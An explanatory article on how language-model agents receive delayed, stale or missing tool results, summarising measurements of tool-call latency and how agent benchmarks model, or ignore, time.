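# How language-model agents handle delayed and noisy tool feedback, and why benchmarks rarely model tool latency

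## How an agent gets feedback, and what it means for the world to wait

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by taking actions and reading their results. The model produces only text, so it acts by writing a tool call, a structured request to run a function, command or web service outside the model. Whatever the tool sends back, called the tool result, is the model's feedback on the action. Coding assistants work this way, as do agents that search the web, book travel or manage servers.

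Tool results can be late or wrong. A test suite can run for minutes, and a web service can drop a request, return an error, or give outdated information. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules, but most benchmarks leave out these delays and errors. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes most of them as static or synchronous, meaning that the environment (everything the agent's tools can read or change) stays the same until the agent acts. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that existing tests largely overlook how long tools take to respond. Both papers introduce benchmarks to fill this gap.

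### The agent loop

The program around the model, which runs its tool calls and feeds back the results, is the harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and generates a response, a step known as inference. If the response contains a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the call and its output to the prompt under a shared identifier, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another call. One model response, together with whatever comes back before the next response, makes up a turn. (Bolin gives the word a wider sense, covering everything from the user's request to the final reply.)

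This growing text is the model's context, and it is the model's only information about the task's progress. The model does not run between responses, so it cannot register time passing. A result that took 40 milliseconds looks the same in the context as one that took 40 seconds, unless the tool or the harness includes the time with the result.

According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything itself; other code does the work and returns the result to the conversation. The usual conversation format makes the model wait for that result. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* requires a tool result to come immediately after its tool call, so a harness cannot leave a gap and fill it later. For the model to continue before the tool finishes, the harness must put something in the result's place, such as a note that the job is still running. Otherwise the sequence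 is strictly serial. As *SPORK* (2026), a proposal for speeding up agents, describes it, the tool cannot start until the model has finished writing the call, and the model cannot start its next response until the result arrives.

### How a benchmark scores an agent

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* names the parts of such a test. A task has defined inputs and criteria for success. Each attempt is a trial, and evaluators run several because a model's output varies between runs. A grader scores the trial from its transcript (the full record of what the model wrote and what the tools returned) or its outcome (the final state of the environment). The two can differ, as when an agent writes that it has booked a flight but the airline's database holds no reservation.

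SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, gives the agent reported problems from public Python projects and then runs each project's test suite. A solution passes if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. WebArena, which tests agents in a web browser, checks the page the agent ended on and the data behind it, such as whether an order exists.

Anthropic's worked examples for a coding agent and a customer-support agent record latency, but only as a metric logged beside the grades, and it measures the speed of the model's own output. Neither example has a grader that fails an agent for acting too late. The nearest thing to a deadline is the support example's limit of ten turns, but a turn can take any length of time.

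### Two assumptions in one

A synchronous interface combines two assumptions: the agent does nothing until the tool's result arrives, and the world waits for the agent, meaning nothing in the environment changes until the agent acts.

*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a world that waits as a synchronous loop. The environment stays in state $s_t$ while the model reasons for any length of time. When the model returns an action $a_t$, the environment moves to its next state, $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$, where $T$ is the rule that determines the next state from the current state and the action. In the paper's real-time loop, the environment moves at a fixed interval $\Delta$, whether or not the model has finished. If no action is ready, $T$ is applied with an empty action. In the game Frogger, where a frog has to cross a busy road, the cars then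 advance a square while the frog stays in its lane. If the interval is long enough that the model always finishes in time, the real-time loop becomes the synchronous one. Whether a world waits therefore depends partly on how fast it changes compared with the agent, and a benchmark that freezes its environment is a fair model of one that changes slowly.

Either assumption can fail while the other holds. Shi and colleagues drop the assumption that the agent waits for each result, but keep the assumption that the world doesn't change in the meantime. Their benchmark gives the agent two or three unrelated tasks at once, each a fixed chain of calls. When the agent makes its first call, the environment replies that the result is not available yet. The agent may wait, or it may start another task and come back when the result arrives some turns later. Because the environment doesn't change on its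 own, the agent can only lose time or lose track of where it was in a task. One common error is continuing a task before receiving the result that the next step needs.

*RT-Safe* (2026) reports an experiment on the other assumption, with agents that move around a simulated space. In one condition the simulator froze while the model was deciding, and in the other it kept running. Across 288 model-task pairings, the agents finished the task more than 90% of the time in both conditions, but the share of runs they finished safely fell from 19.8% with the simulator frozen to 0.7% with it running. Passive contacts while the model was still deciding rose from zero to about 34 per episode. The agents also received different timing instructions in the two conditions, but these contacts can't happen in a frozen simulator, whatever the instructions are.

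A benchmark that pauses the world while an agent decides hides what the agent would have lost by doing nothing. *AutoPILOT* (2026) sorts its test games by this loss. In some, an idle agent loses health, a life or the whole attempt, while in others, such as a truck race, the game keeps moving and the agent loses only time.

A world can also have many events and still wait for the agent. *ARE* (2025), which describes the simulation platform under Gaia2, contrasts it with VendingBench, a benchmark built around a simulated business. In VendingBench, time advances only when the agent acts, and the agent learns of customers' purchases in one batch each simulated morning.

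Both assumptions fail when an agent hands parts of a job to other agents, called subagents, that work in parallel while it carries on. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one subagent reports that a program passes its tests, and a second subagent then tidies up the code. The report now describes an earlier version of the program, but no message marks it as outdated.

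### Updating a web service

For example, an agent might be asked to move a company's web service from version 1 to version 2 and tell the team once version 2 is live. The service runs as three copies under Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. A colleague can also change the service at any time.

The agent's command returns at once. In Kubernetes' walkthrough *Update a Deployment Without Downtime*, `kubectl set image` prints a line ending in "image updated". At that point only the written specification of the service has changed. Kubernetes then replaces the running copies a few at a time, which takes about 40 seconds in this example. In *Learning to Wait*, She, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated such operations with similar assumed averages of 35 seconds for a new version and 45 seconds for a restart. The durations of real tool calls vary far more widely.

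Even an agent that checks its work can go wrong here. If it looks up the version in the specification, it sees the new number while old copies are still serving customers. It needs to run `kubectl rollout status` instead. In the sample output from Kubernetes, this first reports that 2 out of 3 copies have been updated, and ends with "successfully rolled out". A grader has the same difficulty. If it inspects the running copies five seconds after the update command, it fails an agent that did everything right.

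### Four delays

Tool latency is the time from issuing a tool call to receiving its result. It is very short for the update command. If the agent then runs the status command and lets it run until the update finishes, that call's latency is about 40 seconds. The underlying process is the same, but the agent's choice of call determines whether the delay appears as a slow tool or as a fast tool with a slow effect.

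Inference latency is the time the model takes to produce its next response. She et al. found it too variable to subtract from the waiting time. Sometimes a model wrote its next command immediately, and sometimes it reasoned for so long that the operation could finish first. An agent that reasons for 45 seconds before checking on the service may find it already updated and have nothing in its context to suggest that the update took any time.

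Then there is the delay before an action takes effect, which in the example is the 40 seconds between "image updated" and version 2 being live on all three copies. It can occur in games too, where a finished decision may have to wait for the next tick of the game's clock. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, keep this apart from the model's own slowness with two measures. If the agent observes the game at time $t^o$, the response arrives at $t^r$ and the game applies the action at $t^a$, then

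$$L = t^r - t^o, \qquad A = t^a - t^o.$$

$L$ is the response latency and $A$ is the action age. The difference between them is how long the decision waited to take effect. The result depends on the state of the game at $t^a$. In one round of Snake, a left turn was safe when the model saw the board. But the response took 824 milliseconds and the snake moved every 667, so the snake moved another square down before turning left and hit a deadly obstacle.

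The fourth delay is the time between an outside event and the agent learning of it. In Gaia2, the harness queues notifications and inserts them into the context just before the model's next response, so the model doesn't see a notification that arrives while it is generating until it has finished. A policy determines which events produce notifications. On the lowest setting, only user messages do. The default setting adds events such as new emails and calendar changes. The agent discovers other events only by checking for them. In the service example, if no notification is set up for changes to the service and the colleague intervenes at second 25, the agent learns of it at its next status query, or never if it makes no further query.

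### Delay, noise and the timeout

Noise is feedback that is missing, incomplete, erroneous or irrelevant, whether or not it comes on time. A status report that arrives a minute late can still be accurate. Froger and colleagues test timing and noise separately. One group of Gaia2 scenarios requires the agent to act at the right time, while another injects random tool failures, changes to the inputs that tools expect, and distractions such as spam. The remedies also differ, because waiting helps when a tool is slow but doesn't correct a wrong answer.

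A stale result was true when the tool produced it but no longer describes the environment when the agent reads or acts on it. It can be as harmful as an error, but inspecting the tool would reveal no fault because the environment changed after the tool produced the result.

A timeout, the limit after which a caller stops waiting, mixes delay with noise. The tool that runs commands in Codex has a setting for it. When the limit is reached, the caller gets no result instead of a late one, but the action may continue, especially if it is running on another machine. Anthropic's format for tool results has an optional error flag. If the harness sets that flag after a timeout without an explanation, the model gets the same signal whether the request never reached the service or the action is proceeding normally and needs another ten seconds.

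The table shows four cases of the service update. In each, the agent sends its command at second 0 and has to determine whether version 2 is live.

| Feedback | What the agent reads | How the service stands when the agent acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | "Successfully rolled out", at second 0 | Version 2 is live. Only a simulator that completes the update within the command behaves this way. |
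| Late | Nothing until second 40, then "successfully rolled out" | Version 2 is live. |
| Stale | "Successfully rolled out", at second 40 | The agent announces version 2 at second 60. The colleague ordered version 1 back at second 45, and the copies are already changing over. |
| Missing | A timeout error, at second 30 | Some copies run version 2, and the rest will follow by second 40. |

The model's context contains the same text in the immediate, late and stale cases. In the stale case, the agent would have to query the service again to learn that anything had changed, and the new answer could also become outdated while the model wrote its announcement.

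## How long tool calls take in practice

Real tool calls take from a few milliseconds to several hours. In 2026, several research groups logged these durations, mostly to make model servers more efficient. A server holds a session's data in costly GPU memory while the agent waits for a tool, so it helps the operator to know how long the wait will last. The logs record durations but not accuracy, so they cannot show whether a slow call led an agent to a worse decision.

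### A few slow calls take most of the time

Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, collected 432,510 tool calls from 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Codex or Claude Code. The sessions come from the group's own daily work between September 2025 and June 2026, so other workplaces may differ.

Half of the calls finished within 0.3 seconds (the median), 90% within 13.6 seconds (the 90th percentile), and 99% within 3.6 minutes (the 99th percentile). The mean was 18.4 seconds, so more than 90% of calls were faster than average.

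Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed. In the strict definition, the probability that a duration $X$ exceeds $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that $e^{\lambda x}P(X > x) \to \infty$ for every $\lambda > 0$. Engineers often use the term more loosely, for data in which a few very large values make up much of the total. In the TraceLab data, calls longer than a minute were 4% of all calls and 85% of all tool time. Since the mean across all calls was 18.4 seconds, this implies that the slow calls averaged roughly six minutes and the other 96% less than three seconds.

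The mean is still the right figure for estimating a total, such as the tool time for a thousand calls, but it is a poor predictor of how long any one call will take. A simulator that delayed every call by 18.4 seconds would reproduce the total waiting time but never reach the 30-second timeout in the web service example.

Even for a single tool, slow calls can raise the average well above the time most calls take. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, on five benchmarks. In one configuration on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, 691 shell commands took an average of 15.8 seconds, but three-quarters finished within 4.3 seconds.

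### The chance of meeting a slow call

Slow calls can be rare among calls and still common among tasks, because a task contains many calls. If each call has probability $p$ of being very slow, independently of the others, then a task with $n$ calls meets at least one slow call with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If calls are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 falls in the slowest 1% is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. With 69 calls, the chance passes one half. In the TraceLab data, the slowest 1% of calls took more than 3.6 minutes. 4% of calls took more than one minute, and the chance of at least one of these in 50 calls is 87%. Fifty calls is a lot for a single request, since the median request led to two calls and only one in ten led to 30 or more. But it is ordinary for a whole session, since the median session had 25 calls and one in ten had at least 176.

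Real calls are not independent. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) observed 144 runs of Claude Code on tasks from SWE-rebench, another software-engineering benchmark. In 85% of the runs with one model and 97% with the other, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row. A slow test suite is usually slow every time, so fewer tasks have a slow call, but those that do tend to have several. In an extreme case, all the slow calls might fall in one task out of 50 and make up half of that task's calls. The overall rate of slow calls would still be 1%, but only 2% of tasks would be affected.

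Data from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, suggest that slow calls are spread more widely than that. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined published runs and counted the calls that had not finished normally when the harness reported back to the model. In harnesses that type commands into a persistent terminal through a multiplexer, these made up 6.0% of calls but appeared in 56.1% of trials. In harnesses that connect to commands through simple pipes, they made up 0.7% of calls and appeared in 8.5% of trials. The two groups check for results at different moments, so their rates are not directly comparable.

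A task can also be slow even when no single call is. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) measured the latency of complete requests to several agents and found 95th percentiles up to 6.6 times the median. The main cause was agents that made no progress but kept calling models and tools.

### Tools' share of an agent's time

Tool latency can also be measured as a share of the agent's running time. Zheng and colleagues did this for their 144 runs, 33 with Claude Haiku 4.5 over the internet and 111 with GLM-4.7-Flash on a local GPU. In *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared three open-source harnesses: OpenHands, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw. They sampled 20 tasks from each of three benchmarks and repeated every task five times with Qwen3.6-35B, using their measurement system, Aries.

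Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) covered the widest range of work in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*. They instrumented ten applications, including ones for searching documents, browsing the web, coding, operating a desktop computer and running machine-learning experiments. In five of them, tools and other components outside the language model took the largest share of the time or came close to it.

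| Study | Work | Time in tools | Measured against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Software engineering, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% on average | Active time, without start-up |
| Zheng and colleagues | Software engineering, GLM-4.7-Flash | 34.9% on average | Active time, without start-up |
| Park and colleagues | Software, terminal and research tasks | 13% to 48% | Total latency |
| Chang and colleagues | Operating a desktop | Over 70%, in the desktop sandbox | Total execution time |
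| Chang and colleagues | Machine-learning research | 90%, in running experiments | Total execution time |
| Yuan and colleagues | Five benchmarks, including coding, data analysis and web research | 2% to 29% | Total execution time |
| Zhu and colleagues | Everyday coding | About 60% | Time from a user's request to the reply |

(A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the agent's actions cannot affect other systems.)

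Individual tasks differ widely from these averages. In single runs by Zheng and colleagues, tools took from 0% to 86% of active time. With Haiku, the median was 11.6%, well below the mean, because a minority of runs spent far longer in tools. In the Aries experiments, tool durations ranged over several orders of magnitude. The 48% figure came from one combination, Hermes Agent on Terminal-Bench 2.

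The tools' share of time also depends on what is counted in the total. In AgentCgroup, preparing the container and starting the agent took 31% to 48% of the full task time, so when Zheng and colleagues included that time, the tools' share fell to between 13% and 24%. In TraceLab, tools took about 60% of the time that users spent waiting for a reply, but only 4.8% of the time from the start of a session to its end, because people left sessions open for hours.

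Tools also take up a larger share of the total time when the model is faster, so a low share doesn't show that the tools are fast. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) reports times for an agent that extracts data from datasheets, with a single run for each of three models. The tools took 9 to 12 seconds on average with every model. That was 14.4% of the total with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which finished in 72 seconds, but 8.3% with GPT-5.1, which took 147. Chang and colleagues produced a similar shift in their desktop agent by changing only how many requests the model server processed together. The desktop took most of the time when the server processed one request at a time, but with four, the model generated text about four times more slowly and became the bottleneck.

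Most of these measurements come from coding and terminal work, where the slow operations are mainly tests, builds and installations. Other work has different slow operations. Among the benchmarks Yuan and colleagues ran, tools took the largest share of total time on GAIA, a set of general research questions, because the agent had to search for and fetch web pages. On DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark, the model took at least 96% of the time.

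### Why the type of tool is a poor guide

Some tools take a predictable amount of time. In AgentCgroup, reading or editing a file took less than half a second on average. General tools are harder to predict, above all the shell, which can run almost any program. In *CacheWise*, Tiwari, Peter and colleagues (2026) logged researchers' use of Claude Code. In two of their examples from the shell tool, listing a directory took 49 milliseconds, while running a project's tests took tens of seconds. Chang and colleagues found a similar spread within one run of a coding agent, where the slowest command, a package installation, took 171 times as long as the fastest, a small text edit.

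The average duration of a shell call depends on the task and the model, because agents use the shell for different things. In AgentCgroup, test runs accounted for 73.3% of shell time with Haiku but 44.5% with GLM, which spent much of the rest on short Python programs. Web tool times vary as well. On GAIA, fetching a page took 29.8 seconds on average when Gemma reasoned before acting and 4.0 seconds when it did not.

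Even the same work can take different amounts of time. When Chang and colleagues ran one installation task in eight sandboxes at once, it took an average of 54 seconds if each sandbox had its own processors and 66 seconds if all eight shared a pool. Agents also add variation by choosing different approaches. Zheng and colleagues gave Claude Code one task three times, and it produced three different solutions in 402, 222 and 259 seconds. Zhu and colleagues therefore suggest predicting a call's duration from the tool's name, the requested operation and recent durations.

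### Approval, harness overhead and time limits

The time from call to result includes the tool's own running time and the time the harness takes to start the command and pass back its output. The harness may also have to wait for a person's permission. Zhu and colleagues studied 253,391 calls in Codex logs, which record both the full wait and the time the tool itself ran. The difference totaled 77.8 hours, or 18.6% of the full wait. It was 0.13 seconds for the median call but 10 seconds at the 99th percentile. The researchers suspect that requests for approval cause the long waits, although the logs do not identify these requests. For the tool that starts shell commands, the full wait was 97.8 hours, and the commands ran for only 33.8 of them.

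Harnesses also limit how long a call may last, which affects the durations recorded in logs. Yang and colleagues tested eight harnesses and found that Codex returns control to the model after 10 seconds while the command keeps running. Claude Code moves a command to the background after 120 seconds, and mini-SWE-agent, a small research harness, kills it after 30 seconds. A Codex agent that starts a 40-second service update may therefore get a first result after 10 seconds and spend the other 30 in follow-up calls. Codex makes these calls with a tool that can also send input to a running program. In TraceLab, this tool accounted for about a quarter of the timed calls and three-quarters of the waiting time.

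Logs of individual calls can understate how long the underlying operations take. If a harness kills a command at 30 seconds, the log shows only that the command needed more than 30 seconds. Some commands would never finish because they are waiting for input that nobody will provide.

Long operations can be common even when few calls time out. In 52,953 shell calls from a team of six developers, Yang and colleagues found only 81 that the harness had stopped at a time limit. A third of these were loops that the agent had written to wait for unfinished work, such as a build. The agents also issued 2,910 commands only to check whether a process was still running.

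People cause the longest gaps. Chang and colleagues examined 35,037 sessions of a coding agent in commercial use over 24 hours. The median session spent only 20% of its lifetime running models or tools and the rest waiting, for example for an approval or the user's next instruction. Most waits lasted between one and ten minutes. Only the wait for approval is part of tool latency, because it delays the result of a call the model has already made.

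Logs that record only the model's activity don't separate waits for tools from waits for people. In *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026) measured the gaps between model calls in three Microsoft 365 services for office work: a research agent, an assistant and a chat service. Across the services, the median gap ranged from 8 to 10 seconds and the 99th percentile from 20 to 93 minutes. The research agent's logs also marked where each user request began. Gaps before a new request made up 7% of its gaps but 92.6% of its idle time, and the median gap within a request was 7.5 seconds. Without those markers, much of the time people spent reading and thinking would look like waiting for slow tools.

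## Why most agent benchmarks leave latency out, and how it can be put in

Most widely used agent benchmarks do not account for how long tool calls take. A slow call changes neither the task nor the score unless the run hits a time limit. Researchers state some of the reasons for this, and the rest are inferred from how the software works. Most of these reasons are objections to waiting in real time rather than to modeling time. Recent benchmarks represent time in four ways that other groups can reproduce.

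### How the main benchmarks treat time

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of benchmark in which the environment stays still while the agent reasons. In the first, the environment never changes on its own, while in the second it could, but the program pauses it. The paper's examples of the second kind include HAZARD, a decision-making benchmark. Removing the pause might be enough to bring time into HAZARD. A benchmark like WebArena would also need new events, such as a shop running out of an item halfway through a purchase.

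The table shows how other researchers describe seven common benchmarks. An asynchronous executor is a component that can return a tool's result some time after the call.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Treatment of time |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answers research questions | Synchronous; only the final answer counts (Froger and colleagues) |
| SWE-bench | Repairs Python projects | The environment pauses while the agent works (*ARE*) |
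| WebArena | Carries out tasks in a web browser | Nothing changes during a run (Wen and colleagues) |
| AppWorld | Uses simulated everyday apps | The environment changes only when the agent acts (Froger and colleagues) |
| BFCL v3 | Calls functions in several steps | No asynchronous executor (Shi and colleagues) |
| τ-bench | Serves customers | The environment pauses while the agent works (*ARE*) |
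| τ²-bench | Serves customers who can also act on the environment | Synchronous (Froger and colleagues) |

These labels describe how the benchmark treats time, not how fast its tools are. A GAIA agent searches the real web, where pages take seconds to load and, as *ARE* points out, the content keeps changing. The agent waits for each page, but the wait doesn't affect whether its answer is correct. Terminal-Bench also exposes agents to real delays, as the unfinished commands in its published runs showed. Schneider and colleagues regard a group of environments as mostly static, including OSWorld, in which the agent operates a desktop computer.

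Many of these descriptions come from researchers who were introducing a benchmark with a clock or delays, so they had an interest in emphasizing the gap. But a comparison made for a different purpose also leaves time out. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* presents a test framework for business tasks and sets four requirements for a benchmark: an environment that keeps its state, a controlled set of tools, a simulated user who answers questions, and isolated runs that evaluators can repeat. It compares ten other benchmarks on these requirements, including OSWorld and six of the seven in the table. A designer could meet all four requirements without considering how long a tool call takes.

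Some benchmarks are exceptions. Shi and colleagues compared six benchmarks with their own and found that two, TimeArena and Robotouille, have an asynchronous executor, but neither tests agents on function calls. Pan and colleagues note that VideoGameBench can run its games live or paused.

### Time limits let latency in

Latency still affects scores when a benchmark stops a run after a fixed amount of real time. In Async-RBench, Zeng and colleagues end a run after 2,400 seconds and allow the main agent at most 100 responses. GPT-6.1-sol took an average of 19 seconds per response in the games of Pan and colleagues. At that speed, 100 responses would take about 1,900 seconds, leaving 500 seconds for tools, or five seconds per response. If slow servers made each response take a third longer, the responses alone would exceed the limit, and the run would end early even though the agent had made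 the same decisions.

A time limit applies to the sum of inference latency, tool latency and any time spent queued at the provider, but it produces only a pass or a fail, so readers can't tell from the score alone whether the agent chose badly or the server was busy. Zeng and colleagues repeat runs that suffered infrastructure failures, which deals with crashes but not necessarily ordinary slowness.

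Limits on single commands have a similar effect. The harness mini-SWE-agent kills a command after 30 seconds, so its agent could never watch the 40-second service update to the end in one call. The limit therefore tests how the agent handles time, though the benchmark's designers may never have intended that.

### The inherited loop and the message format

Agent benchmarks resemble the environments used in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error. She et al. associate the synchronous assumption with frameworks such as Gymnasium, a standard interface for these environments. Wen et al. show the loop of an older framework, OpenAI Gym, in which the environment moves forward only inside a function named `step`. A command counts as one step no matter how long it runs.

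Designers may have omitted latency out of habit, because they inherited this loop. This is an inference, since both groups describe the resemblance but neither investigates the designers' motives. The software did not require benchmarks to be synchronous, and the loop is easy to change. Wen and colleagues altered two lines, so that one limits the thinking time and the other supplies a default action if the agent has none ready. Reinforcement-learning researchers had already published work on delayed actions and asynchronous environments by 2020. Froger and colleagues later rebuilt τ-bench, τ²-bench, GAIA, BFCL v3 and VendingBench on a platform that has a clock, and found that it could reproduce them faithfully.

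Message formats may have reinforced the habit, although this too is an inference. Anthropic's format requires a tool result immediately after each call, and a benchmark that returns each result without delay fits this rule without extra work.

The rule is only a small obstacle, because a placeholder can stand in for the result, as it does in Shi and colleagues' AsyncTool. AsyncTool also requires the agent to label each call with its task, so that the harness can keep several unfinished tasks separate. Froger and colleagues avoid the providers' formats by having their agents write a thought and an action as text, which works with any model.

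A model may handle placeholders badly even if the format allows them. According to Schneider and colleagues, developers train agents on tasks in which the environment pauses until the agent acts, so the models have had little practice with pending results.

### Reproducible results

Several groups cite reproducibility as a concern. If a tool takes two seconds in one laboratory and 20 in another, the agents may see events in a different order, which makes their scores hard to compare. Zeng and colleagues write that natural arrivals of results are hard to reproduce. Wen and colleagues simulate their games to keep out variation from hardware. She and colleagues simulate Kubernetes for control and reproducibility, and acknowledge that this leaves out disturbances such as uneven network delays.

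One of Microsoft's tasks shows why designers want this control. A traveler asks for a quiet hotel room, and the agent has to add the request to the booking and close the support ticket. The program then computes a hash of the whole database, which is a short fingerprint of its data, and compares it with the hash of the expected result. This works only if the benchmark controls the database's starting state and every way the records can change. If a colleague edited another booking during the run, the hashes would differ and a correct agent would fail.

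But a changing environment can still be controlled. *ARE* describes a platform that takes events from a queue in a fixed order and behaves the same way given the same starting state and random seed. The expected database could therefore include the colleague's edit.

The timing of the agent's own actions still varies, which makes grading harder. In the service example, suppose the colleague orders a return to version 1 at second 45. An agent would be right to announce version 2 at second 41 but wrong to do so at second 60. The final records would show the same announcement and the same version of the service in both cases. Grading has to account for when the agent acted, so Froger and colleagues check each action that changes something instead of only the final state.

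Results on static benchmarks also vary randomly between runs. Microsoft tested each model 20 times on each of 507 tasks. The best model, GPT-5.4, succeeded in 65% of all attempts but passed only 128 tasks on all 20 attempts. Repeated runs could also average out the effect of random delays, though evaluators would need more runs.

### Hosting speed

A timed score also depends on the speed of the computers that run the model. The same model can respond quickly from one provider and slowly from another, or quickly at night and slowly at noon. Wen and colleagues raise this concern and wanted a measure of time that does not depend on hardware. Froger and colleagues found that success on their timed tasks depended on reliable servers as well as fast models. Service problems other than delay can also affect results. For example, Froger and colleagues' requests to Grok-4 often came back empty, which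 made its scores vary widely.

Speed matters, however, to someone choosing an agent. Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1-sol with Jev, a faster model that chooses among predefined actions, on games, and the leader changed when the games no longer paused for each response. A ranking from paused games would mislead a user who needs an agent for live games.

Evaluators can publish both timed and untimed scores. Pan and colleagues ran the same games paused and at 1, 1.5 and 2 times normal speed, with the same instructions, legal actions and random seeds. Froger and colleagues repeated their timed tasks in an "instant" mode, which removes the model's generation time. The difference between the timed and untimed scores estimates how much the agent's slowness lowered its score. Evaluators still need to report the date and provider with the timed score, because both affect it.

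### The cost of waiting

Real waiting can make an evaluation impractically long. When Wen and colleagues checked their simulation against real time, they let the environment advance every six minutes, so a full game of 100 steps would last ten hours. Short delays also add up over many runs. Microsoft's evaluation tested 12 models on 507 tasks with 20 attempts at each, which comes to 121,680 runs. One 40-second service update in each run would add 1,352 hours of waiting, although doing runs in parallel would shorten it.

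Froger and colleagues keep delays short by limiting their timed tasks to five minutes, partly to make evaluation easier. Other designers may have left delays out for the same reason, but this is an inference.

A simulated clock avoids most of this waiting. *ARE* describes a platform that skips to the next scheduled event when an agent calls a tool to wait, so scenarios that would last hours can finish in minutes. A machine can also work on other runs while it waits for a call to finish.

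### Environments that really are static

A frozen environment may accurately represent the task. Schneider and colleagues write that synchronous training works well for coding and most computer use because these environments are naturally static. A copy of a software project on one machine, for example, does not change while the model thinks. In mathematics and code generation, according to She and colleagues, an action usually finishes within the time the interaction takes. They believe that research on such tasks has hidden the problem of delayed effects.

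This is a good reason to freeze the project in SWE-bench, but it doesn't justify ignoring how long tools take to run. A frozen project can still have a slow test suite, and the agent then has to decide whether to wait, do something else or run fewer tests.

Projects also stop being static once several people or agents work on them. Forty of the 200 tasks in Async-RBench come from SWE-bench. Zeng and colleagues adapted them for a main agent with subagents, so a report about the code can be out of date when it arrives. The original tasks are static because each agent works on a private copy of the project. That is a reasonable way to test whether an agent can fix a bug, but we can learn little from it about work on a shared project.

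### Four ways to represent time

The most direct way to include latency is to run the benchmark in real time. Pan and colleagues do this by running each game at a set pace while the model responds. The score reflects every source of delay, including the provider's servers, so repeating the test on another day may give a different result. The methods in the table replace real time with something a program can count or control.

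| What determines when things happen | Example | What the 40-second service update becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | AsyncTool (Shi and colleagues) | A result that arrives a set number of turns after the call |
| Generated tokens | Real-Time Reasoning Gym (Wen and colleagues) | A change that takes effect after the model has written about 850 tokens |
| A simulated clock | Gaia2 (Froger and colleagues) | An event scheduled 40 simulated seconds after the command |
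| Progress in the task | Async-RBench (Zeng and colleagues) | A report that the program holds until the task reaches a chosen state |

### Counting turns

AsyncTool counts delay in turns. Shi and colleagues set the delay to two turns in one experiment and drew it at random in others, either from zero to one turn or from one to two. With a two-turn delay, the agent would start the service update, read that the result was not available yet, and work on another task until the result came. If the delay is fixed, two agents that make the same calls receive the same messages at the same points, whatever hardware they run on.

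But a turn has no fixed length. A 40-second update lasts eight turns for an agent that takes five seconds per turn, and two turns for an agent that takes 20. A designer who sets the delay to two turns is in effect assuming that the agent takes 20 seconds per turn.

Counting turns also leaves out the time a model spends reasoning, so a model that reasons for an hour before its next call uses no more turns than one that responds immediately. The AsyncTool environment changes only through the agent's own calls, so no colleague can order version 1 back in the meantime. The method is best suited to questions about the order of events, such as whether an agent tries to use a result it has not received.

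### Counting generated tokens

A language model writes its output one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Wen and colleagues use the number of generated tokens as their unit of time. If each token takes the same time to write, then $N_T$ tokens take

$$T = N_T \times \text{TPOT},$$

where TPOT is the time per output token. In their games, the environment advances each time the agent has generated a fixed number of tokens, from 32,000 in the slowest setting to 4,000 in the fastest. Schneider and colleagues use the same unit for their version of Frogger but test much shorter intervals, from 400 tokens down to 50.

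Wen and colleagues checked the assumption by comparing token counts with running times on DeepSeek's servers. They fitted a straight line:

$$T = 0.0473\,N + 334.55,$$

with $T$ in seconds and $N$ the number of tokens. The line accounted for 99.86% of the variation in running time. This is strong support for the method over long runs. It is weaker support for single responses, because the constant term of more than five minutes does not depend on the token count and is equivalent to about 7,000 tokens.

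At 0.0473 seconds per token, the 40-second service update equals about 846 tokens. A model that reasoned for that long before checking would find version 2 live. A model that wrote only a 50-token status command would advance the clock by less than three seconds, so it would need about 17 checks to see the update finish. A command to sleep for 40 seconds would be sensible, but it would barely advance the clock because the command itself is only a few tokens long. To fix this, a designer would have to convert the tool's running time into tokens and add it to the count. The published games did not need this step because their actions are simple moves.

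Token counts also leave out queues at the provider and the time a model takes to read its context, which Wen and colleagues consider negligible for long sequences. Comparing different models is a larger problem, because one model may split a sentence into more tokens than another, or generate each token several times faster. Wen and colleagues warn that such comparisons may be unfair, and they intend their games for comparing agent designs that use the same model or model family.

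### A simulated clock

Gaia2 uses a simulated clock that includes the time the model takes to generate responses. Froger and colleagues pause the simulation while the model responds, then move the clock forward by the generation time when they resume. This lets them exclude delays caused by outages and rate limits. For example, if a provider rejects requests for 90 seconds and then generates a response in eight, the clock can advance by eight seconds instead of 98.

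In a Gaia2 version of the service update, the command would return at once, and the program would schedule version 2 to go live 40 simulated seconds later. The colleague's change could be scheduled for second 45. If the agent used the waiting tool to wait 40 simulated seconds, it would get its next turn almost immediately in real time.

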